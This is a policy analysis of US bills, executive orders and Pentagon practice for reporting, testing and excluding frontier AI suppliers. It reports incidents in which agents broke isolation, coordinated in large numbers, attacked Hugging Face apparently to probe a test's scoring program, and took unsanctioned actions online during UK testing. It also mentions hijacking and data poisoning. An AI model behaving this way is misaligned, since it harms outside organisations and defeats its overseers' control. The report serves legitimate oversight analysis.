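The Ding case also exposes a weakness in every reporting deadline, because a 72-hour clock starts only when the company discovers the theft. By the time Google discovered it, Ding had finished most of his copying. Even then, Google might have been unsure which rule applied. The first item in S. 4656 covers only weights. The second covers people acting for a foreign adversary, and a company may not be able to establish that connection within three days. S. 5601 has a broader list that includes suspected theft, but Google would still have had to decide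 whether data-centre designs affected the security of its models.

Companies that hold classified information must already run insider threat programmes and report certain concerns about employees with security clearances. These rules do little about a researcher who has no clearance and works on the unclassified systems where the company trains its models.

### Vetting and its costs

Banks argues that private companies cannot deal with this threat alone, and he is probably right about foreign intelligence. A developer can check a job applicant's references and criminal record, but it normally has no way to know whether an intelligence service has approached the applicant, whereas the government might. Ties to a foreign country can also be a risk, since its government can put pressure on an employee's relatives who live there.

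Vetting by nationality or ancestry would treat many innocent people as suspects. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in February 2022 after critics said that it had cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent. Similar treatment at AI companies could drive away people they need, some of whom would take their skills to foreign competitors. It could also make the remaining staff less willing to speak up. An engineer who receives a suspicious offer from abroad can provide valuable warning, but may keep quiet if reporting the offer could cost them their job.

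A company that restricted jobs to citizens because of advice issued under the Jackson amendment might be breaking the law. US employers generally may not discriminate by national origin. They also may not reject citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A binding Pentagon clause that reserved certain posts for citizens could meet that exception. Advice under the Jackson amendment probably could not, because the amendment makes that advice voluntary.

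Checks based on the job seem better than checks based on a person's origin. Jackson's amendment takes this approach. Its guidance would identify sensitive roles and recommend measures based on how sensitive their access is. Relatively few employees need to export a frontier model's weights or alter the version the Pentagon uses, so a developer could vet all of them closely and repeat the checks, wherever they were born. A two-person rule for exports would also guard against theft by an American employee who wants money, whom a nationality check would miss.

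Colleagues are often best placed to notice a problem, but they may fear retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending bill from May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, including lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's pending HALO Act would add confidential and anonymous channels for people who report misuse of military AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Neither bill would replace a company's own duty to report, but employees could use these protections if managers kept an incident quiet.

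### Testing the deadlines on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Neither Senate bill applied, because S. 4656 was still pending and S. 5601 did not yet exist.

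The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

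If the attack had counted as an acute risk under S. 5601, OpenAI would have had to notify the Pentagon by 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. Congress would have heard by 30 July.

There are good reasons to call the risk acute. Hundreds of agents from a Pentagon supplier had worked together to break into an outside company, and the measures meant to isolate them had failed. Hugging Face also distributes open-weight models, so an intruder there could conceivably tamper with files that other organisations download and run. The agents' apparent aim was to understand a test, not to damage a military system, which is evidence against an acute risk, but METR published that finding on 26 August, more than a month after the deadline. On 23 July OpenAI would have had to judge the danger without an outside investigation, and it would have been safer to treat the risk as acute.

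If OpenAI had classed the incident as worrying behaviour rather than acute, its report would have been due on 27 July under the seven-day rule, assuming it recognised on 20 July that the matter was material. The Vanguard USA describes the secretary's duty to inform Congress as following only from an acute notice, so a company's choice of category could determine whether the committees hear about an incident promptly.

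S. 4656 avoids this problem because Congress is notified after every initial report, but the incident's category would still affect when. The attack looks like "unauthorized autonomous action", which has a seven-day limit, so Congress might not have heard until 3 August. However, the bill's 72-hour category includes a model's attempts to enter systems that contain model weights. Hugging Face stores many weights, so the shorter limit arguably applies. The guidance that the bill requires could settle such cases with examples.

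The existing DFARS clause would probably not have required OpenAI to report the attack. It would have required a report only if the incident affected OpenAI's own systems for CUI or its operationally critical support.

### The Australian Medicare case

It is harder to say whether the two American bills would require reporting an incident like the access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither bill applied to that incident, and the portal belongs to a foreign government's civilian service, not to the Pentagon. The answer would depend on what part a Pentagon supplier's model played.

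If a supplier's agent enters a portal like this on its own initiative, S. 4656 could require a report within seven days, because "unauthorized autonomous action" is not limited to American systems. If a person uses the model to break in, the developer might instead have to report a failure of its safeguards. If the model only reads public pages, the developer may have nothing to report.

The acute-risk test in S. 5601 would be harder to meet. Exposure of patients' records would be serious for the patients and for Australia, but would not by itself endanger American national security. The case for a 72-hour report would be stronger if the agent had escaped its controls, since it might do the same on a military network, or if the records could help a foreign intelligence service identify Australian soldiers or officials. A developer that considered only the damage to the portal might overlook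 both of these risks.

### Too many reports

S. 4656 would require developers to report attempted attacks as well as successful ones. Hackers frequently target large technology companies, and a developer cannot always tell within 72 hours whether a deceptive email came from a criminal or a foreign adversary, so a cautious company would report both. Vulnerabilities could produce many more reports. For example, any successful attack in CAISI's hijacking competition might count as a material weakness.

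S. 5601 would add regular paperwork. If all eight companies with classified network agreements met its thresholds, the Pentagon would receive at least 32 certifications a year, each covering vetting, access and supply chains. Trained staff could manage that number, but the certifications would be much less useful if an office filed them without comparing each one with the last.

Raising the reporting threshold would help keep minor reports from hiding a serious one, but analysts could then miss patterns across developers. An odd login at one developer may mean little, while the same pattern at three developers in a month could be the first sign of an intelligence operation. Short reports of minor events, perhaps collected monthly, would let analysts look for such patterns without treating each event as an emergency.

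Clear examples would help companies judge what to report. S. 4656 requires the Pentagon to issue them within 90 days of enactment, but new contracts would include the reporting clause after 30 days. Some developers could therefore have to report for up to two months without any official explanation of what is material.

### Legal exposure

A company that reports an incident admits in writing that something went wrong. Customers and shareholders might use that admission in a lawsuit, and the Pentagon might use it to end a contract. S. 4656 would preserve existing legal privileges and have the secretary set up procedures to protect trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities. Its reporting section does not give companies immunity from lawsuits or contract penalties.

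The House draft offers a little more protection. A person who reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Officials could still investigate the report and act on what they found. Wiley suggests that contractors may become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government. Wiley advises contractors, so it has reason to emphasise their worries, but a developer could avoid some reports by showing the Pentagon less.

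Staying silent would also carry a legal risk, especially under S. 5601. A company that knowingly certified false information to win or keep a contract could face a case under the False Claims Act, as MORSECORP did over its cybersecurity score. Certifications would be due every 90 days, so a company would have at least four chances a year to correct a mistake or repeat it. This should encourage lawyers to ask engineers what has changed, but it may also encourage them to word certifications so generally that they are hard to prove false.

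Antitrust law is also a problem, because competitors who exchange information can be suspected of collusion. In July 2026, Schiff and Banks proposed an exemption as an amendment to the Senate's version of the defence act. The amendment (Congressional Record, 2026) would let companies share information in good faith about AI security risks, including weight theft, distillation and backdoors. Companies could also agree to delay a model's release if they first notified the attorney general in writing, and those notices would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

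A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove its good faith. The senators filed the amendment, but filing does not make it part of the bill. The amendment would help security considerably, because a developer that heard of an attack on a competitor's model could prepare for a similar one.

### Who can act on a report

Under S. 4656, the first report goes to the under secretary for research and engineering, who must then pass it to the contracting officer, the Pentagon's AI, information and acquisition chiefs, the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), and Cyber Command. The contracting officer can enforce the contract's terms, the information chief can press for a model's removal from a network, and the NSA can compare the report with what it knows about foreign hackers.

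The bill sets no deadline for passing on the report, and its reporting section does not require any of these officials to respond. It also does not name the FBI, which investigates economic espionage, though the secretary may add other agencies to the list. In an insider case, the FBI should probably receive the report from the start, because the suspect may leave the country or destroy evidence while the report moves through the Pentagon.

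Other bills would add to the agencies that receive incident reports. A draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Lau and colleagues write that Trahan has also been reworking the pending FRONTIER Act, in part to expand incident reporting. A developer that sells to both the military and civilian agencies could end up reporting one theft to the Pentagon, agencies that buy through the GSA, and Commerce, on different forms. Under S. 4656, a company would have to state whether it has told another agency, but that report would not replace the one the bill requires. A common form would save work and make it easier to notice that two agencies were looking at the same incident.

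These recipients might not find out why an incident happened. The pending ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, and recommend how to prevent a repeat. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board could not issue or enforce rules, and that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. The protection from liability could make witnesses more open, but the board would depend on other agencies to act on its recommendations.

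The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new group of House members, also plans to assess incidents quickly and inform Congress's response. A caucus is informal and cannot compel a company to hand over records, so it would rely on members' contacts or on a committee willing to issue a subpoena.

Reporting also does little to limit damage while an attack is under way. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If an agent can complete an attack in two days, a developer's ability to stop it matters more than a report filed on the third day. The Pentagon's most useful response to such a report may be to disconnect the developer's model from Pentagon networks, but it can do so quickly only if the units that depend on the model have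 an alternative.

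## Government testing of models before use

Testing lets officials look for a model's weaknesses themselves, ideally before anyone relies on the model. With a reporting requirement alone, the Pentagon learns of a weakness only after the developer has noticed it. No federal law currently requires developers to submit models for testing before release, so the government depends on voluntary agreements and the terms of its own contracts.

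### What a test can show

Officials test models for at least three things. In a capability test, they check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a network or helping someone make a biological weapon. They often use a version without safeguards to see the most it can do. In a resistance test, they leave the safeguards on and attack the model with jailbreaks and hidden instructions. In a fitness test, they check whether it does a particular job, such as summarising intercepted messages, well enough for the people who will depend on it.

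A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A weak model may look harmless in a capability test and still obey any instruction it finds in an email. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek found something close to this. The Chinese models were worse at hacking tasks than the American ones but much easier to hijack. Similarly, a model that resists every known attack may still misjudge how much fuel a convoy needs.

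The tests also differ in what counts as a good result. A high score on a hacking test is a reason to delay a model's public release, but it may also be a reason for a military cyber unit to buy the model.

Fitness is the hardest of the three to test centrally, because it depends on the documents, tools and users around the model. Agents make it even harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Similarly, a military agent could produce a correct supply list after opening files it had no reason to open.

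### CAISI's voluntary agreements

CAISI does most of its testing before release under agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Their agreements cover evaluations before and after release as well as joint research, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

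By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST says that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which suits capability testing. The agreements allow work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The agreements cover four of the eight companies that the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in May: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (through xAI). Nvidia and Reflection did not sign. CAISI also cannot stop a release. It can tell a developer what it found, but the developer decides whether to make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

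CAISI also began working with the GSA in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). This could help agencies that want to use the testing rights in the GSA's new clause but have no testers of their own.

CAISI is a small and unsettled office. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that it has no permanent basis in law and that the administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his past work at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

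In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on models no longer appeared. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear political appointees could soften its findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring it more money.

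A military user cannot learn from CAISI whether a supplier's latest model is easier to hijack than the previous one unless CAISI publishes its results or someone inside government passes them on.

### Thirty days of early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, to set up two things within 60 days. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the process as follows:

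1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting others, which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get it early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

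The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order also states that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The benchmark is a narrow capability test that covers hacking but not biological or chemical weapons. The order does not require testing how easily an outsider could hijack the model, so NSA testing does not establish that a model is safe to connect to a general's email.

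The White House finished the framework by 3 August and went through it with companies the next day. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of the publicly known details come from people at the August meetings who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Reviewers would keep the models in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part. They reportedly asked companies for models as close to the released version as possible.

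Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to the product people will use, but leaves the developer little time to fix what the reviewers find. Storing unreleased models on government systems gives spies another place they could steal them from, which is presumably why the framework requires access logs.

The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Unlike a closed model, which its developer can withdraw or repair, an open model can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. The framework reportedly says it doesn't restrict open models after release, which is realistic but doesn't explain why the government would decline to review them beforehand. Some of the Pentagon's suppliers publish open models, so part of what the Pentagon buys will fall outside the review.

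Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do well on published questions, and foreign hackers could learn what the NSA worries about. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House won't release it publicly. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Companies that were not in the August meetings cannot easily tell whether a model they are building would qualify.

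It is also unclear how voluntary the review is. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a conference in June that he thought the companies had "all agreed" to the 30 days, according to Military Times. Forlini reports that the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the same month, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available. A developer that saw this would hesitate to refuse a review.

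### The Pentagon's own assessments

Section 1533 of the enacted NDAA for fiscal year 2026 comes closest to requiring a test of whether a model is fit for its use. It orders the Pentagon to form a team, led by its chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses and guidelines for those it may buy. The framework must cover performance, testing procedures, documentation, security and ethical principles. The team must also set up a process for approving individual uses and match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the final use, so a model could be approved for translation but rejected for choosing targets.

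The Pentagon had to create the team by 1 June 2026, must finish the framework by 1 June 2027, and must complete its assessments of major systems by 1 January 2028, more than two years after the law took effect. Developers release several models a year, so most of the models the Pentagon used in 2026 will probably be out of service by then.

Congress left the standards to the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues accept that thresholds written into a statute would soon be out of date, but point out that the law does not define terms such as "governance structures", which makes it hard for legislators to judge whether the team has done its job. The law does require a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of certain milestones, so members will at least be able to ask about the team's work.

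The duty to assess applies to "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users in the department each year. It leaves out systems that staff use only for research or testing. GenAI.mil qualifies, with more than a million users, but an agent that helps 40 planners choose targets would not, even though a mistake could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess these smaller systems. A threshold based on what the system does would fit the law's own idea of risk better, though counting users is easy to administer.

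According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, section 6603 of the same act separately requires the intelligence agencies to write testing standards for publicly available models that they host in classified environments. The standards must cover safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness, among other things.

### The order to move quickly

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments with national-security work to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". They had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to update their purchasing procedures for the "rapid onboarding" of models from several suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from caution to adoption.

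The deadline for faster purchasing fell almost eight months before the Pentagon's assessment framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone would coordinate the two. If nobody does, officials could design a fast purchasing process first and then have to fit the tests into it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires "rigorous security and functionality measures" for AI in national-security work. It gave the Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. If officials followed the whole memorandum, they would have new test methods and faster purchasing at about the same time. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national-security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money.

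Another provision requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could lead to more testing than the drafters may have intended, because officials would need evidence to decide whether to approve each significant update, and the obvious way to get it would be to repeat a short set of tests.

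Early access could ease the conflict between speed and care. If testers had a model for 30 days before its release, they could test its resistance and try it on a few common military tasks. The Pentagon could then approve it in time to meet Hegseth's 30-day target. The executive order does not provide for this. It puts limits on use and disclosure when the government gets access, so a developer might not let the NSA share its test results with the officials who buy models.

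### The Grok case

The Pentagon's dealings with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how little outsiders can learn about testing. Days before xAI received its Pentagon award in July 2025, its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".

In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth about the Pentagon's $200 million contract with xAI. According to her office's summary, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), she asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, what work xAI would do, how the Pentagon would use Grok, and who would be responsible for any security failure. She requested answers by 24 September. She also quoted a former Pentagon contracting official who said the award "came out of nowhere" when other companies had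 been under consideration for months.

In February 2026 news organisations reported that the Pentagon had agreed to use Grok on classified systems. Four days after the first report, the Wall Street Journal described warnings from inside the government. Warren (2026) quoted the article in a second letter, dated 15 March. According to these quotations, the NSA had conducted a classified review and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models. People who had examined Grok for the government considered it more susceptible to data poisoning. The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety and then stepped down, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. Warren wrote that the GSA had also raised concerns, but gave no details of its analysis.

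The claims have very different support.

| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| xAI won an award of up to $200 million | Pentagon announcement, July 2025 | Established |
| The Pentagon cleared xAI's parent company for classified networks | Press reports in February 2026, Pentagon announcement in May | Established |
| An NSA review found concerns particular to Grok | Wall Street Journal, quoted by Warren | Reported; the review is classified |
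| Grok is easier to poison than other models | Unnamed people who reviewed it for the government | Reported, without figures or methods |
| The Pentagon's responsible-AI chief left partly over safety | Wall Street Journal, quoted by Warren | Reported |
| The award "came out of nowhere" | One former contracting official | A single account |
| Musk may have received undue consideration | Warren | A suspicion that she asked the Pentagon to address |

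The poisoning claim is plausible because Musk has publicly invited users of X, his social network, to help train Grok, and some responded with conspiracy theories. But without the NSA's figures, outsiders cannot tell how large the difference from other models was or whether xAI has since reduced it.

Warren also cited Grok's advice on murder and terrorism, its sexual images of children and the exposure of hundreds of thousands of users' chats on Google. All are serious, but their relevance to a classified system differs. The advice shows weak refusals, and the exposed chats suggest careless handling of data on xAI's public service. Neither helps a commander judge whether Grok summarises reports accurately. The last of Warren's ten questions is the most useful here. She asked whether the Pentagon had carried out its usual test and evaluation on Grok and, if so, what it had tested.

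Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for answers by 30 March, unclassified as far as possible. Her office's announcement of the second letter, *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), refers to the September letter but mentions no reply to it. The clearest evidence of the Pentagon's position is that it later included SpaceX, xAI's parent, in the classified network agreements of 1 May and added Grok to GenAI.mil on 31 August. It may have dealt with the NSA's concerns before either step, accepted the risk, or disagreed with the NSA. CAISI's agreement with xAI, signed four days after the May announcement, gives the government another chance to test Grok, though on terms that xAI accepted voluntarily.

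### Tests that got out of hand

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has given an unusually full account of a test that went wrong. It ran AI agents through a hacking challenge 122 times, using several models. According to Cyber Daily, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.

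In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations without permission. The AI Security Institute (2026) counted 19 such actions and says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, dates the activity to 25–28 July, so it may have gone on for three days before anyone noticed. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

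Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. These counts do not show that Mythos 5 is more dangerous, because a fair comparison would need the number of runs each model had, and one persistent agent can account for several actions. Neither company sells its model in the configuration that the institute tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The 8 per cent figure comes from a task that invited hacking, so it does not predict how often an agent would misbehave during routine work such as sorting a ministry's post.

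Even if all 122 runs had been faultless, the result would have given only limited assurance. If the true chance of a fault in one run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no fault in 122 runs is (1 − p)^122. This stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 2.4 per cent, so the tester could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the fault rate is below about 1 in 41. On a platform where people start a million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean more than 20,000 faults daily. The limit applies only if the test resembles real use, and it does not cover a backdoor whose trigger the testers did not enter.

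Other tests in 2026 caused real breaches. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Capability testing is especially prone to this because testers remove safeguards and then encourage the model to attack something.

Isolation is the obvious precaution, though it makes a test less realistic if the agent will later work online. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that containment works before agents resume, and notify the government. Government testers need the same precautions, as the British case shows. An escape could be much more serious if they were running an unreleased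 model on a network with access to military data.

### Should contracts or releases depend on a review?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed compulsory testing for large developers in a letter to the administration on 11 May 2026. The government would test new models before release for their usefulness in cyberattacks and weapons development, and a company whose model failed could not win government contracts. According to CNA, the rule would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would lead on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them.

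Making testing a condition of government contracts requires less new law than a general testing rule, because the government can already refuse to buy a product for many reasons. But a contract condition also has less force. Pentagon awards are small compared with the revenue of a company like OpenAI, which could give them up to avoid a long review and keep selling the model to everyone else, including people who want help with a cyberattack.

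Capability tests are also poorly suited to contracts. The Pentagon might have to reject a model for being good at finding software flaws, even though the Pentagon needs that ability. Resistance and fitness tests make more sense as conditions of purchase because they concern harm to the buyer. The group's thresholds are a related problem, because a small firm that adapts an open-weight model for the military would probably fall below both, although its product might be the easiest to hijack.

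The American AI Security Act, a pending House bill, would require developers to submit certain models for government review before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026, and it will lapse in early January if Congress does not pass it. According to MeriTalk, before releasing a covered model, or deploying one after a substantial modification, a developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

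The main objection is delay. Trump withdrew an earlier version of his executive order amid concern about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The signed order cut the requested access period from 90 days to 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Under the bill, a developer that substantially modified its model every two months could have a model under review all year if the NSA always used its extension. A narrow definition of "substantial" would prevent much of this. Sixty days is also a modest wait for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, particularly if hospitals and utilities use the time to fix their software.

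Opponents can also reasonably call the bill a form of licensing, since a developer that may not release a product until it has followed an agency's recommendations needs something very like a permit. The executive order rules out licensing under its own terms, but Congress can create a licence by law. The present arrangement may not give developers much more freedom. The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview already form a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly challenge. Under the bill, by contrast, the Commerce Department would have to write regulations, which companies could read and normally contest in court.

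The most practical objection is that the government may lack the capacity to review every model. If the eight companies with classified network agreements each submitted four models a year for a 30-day review, reviewers would have two or three models to examine at any time. Each review might cover several kinds of weapon and thousands of attempted attacks, and CAISI has $10 million a year and no permanent head. The NSA has far greater resources, though much of its work has nothing to do with AI. Private evaluators could do some of the work, including those whom developers have offered to place inside their companies. Gottheimer replies that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Without more staff, the bill's deadline would protect developers more than the public, because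 a model that nobody had time to examine could go on sale after the deadline passed.

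## Barring a supplier as a security risk

The Pentagon needs no special power to end the contract for a model it is unhappy with and buy from another developer. A formal exclusion goes further, because it also keeps the supplier's products out of work that other companies do for the government. Congress can exclude a supplier by naming it in a statute. The defence secretary can exclude one under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a law on national security systems, and the head of any agency can do so under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018.

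In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used both of these powers against Anthropic. A federal court in California has struck down one designation, and an appeals court in Washington has upheld the other.

| | Section 1532 of the 2026 NDAA | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Who developed or owns the AI | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
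| Evidence | Name, ownership, location or presence on a list | Risk assessment and written findings | Written findings of a significant risk |
| Notice to the supplier | None beyond the statute | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to reply, which urgency can postpone |
| Reach | The Pentagon and contractors' work for it | Contractors and subcontractors on national security systems | Contractors' and subcontractors' work for the agency |
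| Waiver or appeal | The secretary can waive the ban case by case | Request to the Pentagon, then a district court | Request to the agency, then a federal appeals court |

### Suppliers that Congress names

The precedent is section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, which is aimed mainly at Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. It bars federal agencies from buying the equipment and from contracting with companies that use it, even in parts of their business unrelated to government work. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, and a federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in 2020.

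Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 act, also enacted, applies the same approach to AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may not use or acquire systems from DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a law firm's analysis, lists the other developers that the ban covers:

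- companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, including through an indirect stake of 20 per cent;
- companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under foreign control or influence from one of them that nobody has mitigated;
- companies on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several trade blacklists;
- companies on a government list of Chinese military companies.

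Officials therefore need evidence about who developed and owns a model, but not about how it behaves. DeepSeek's models would still be barred even if the company fixed every weakness that CAISI found. The secretary can grant waivers for research, training and evaluation, and for work such as counterterrorism, so the Pentagon can still study models that its adversaries use.

A company that officials put on a list may have more protection than one that Congress names, which gets no hearing. On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, ruled on a complaint from Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer on the list of military companies. The court held that the government should have notified Hesai, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. The court left Hesai on the list while officials reconsidered.

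Freshfields expects that contractors, including subcontractors far down the supply chain, will have to certify that they use no barred AI in Pentagon work. A false certification could lead to a case under the False Claims Act.

### Powers that officials can use themselves

Congress passed the law that became section 3252 in 2010, because it feared that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" the system, so as to spy on it or degrade it. The secretary has to take several steps before excluding anyone:

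1. Consult procurement officials. Pentagon regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.
2. Find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
3. Notify congressional committees, explaining which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

He can then exclude the supplier from national security systems and from the information technology that goes into them. Section 3252 doesn't let him control other agencies' purchases or order defence contractors to drop a supplier from unrelated business.

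FASCSA covers information technology across the federal government and defines the risk more broadly. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the risk can come from "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The act also created a council of agencies that can recommend wider exclusion orders. Hegseth used a separate power in the act that lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases.

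### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and recorded no supply chain risk before March 2026. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

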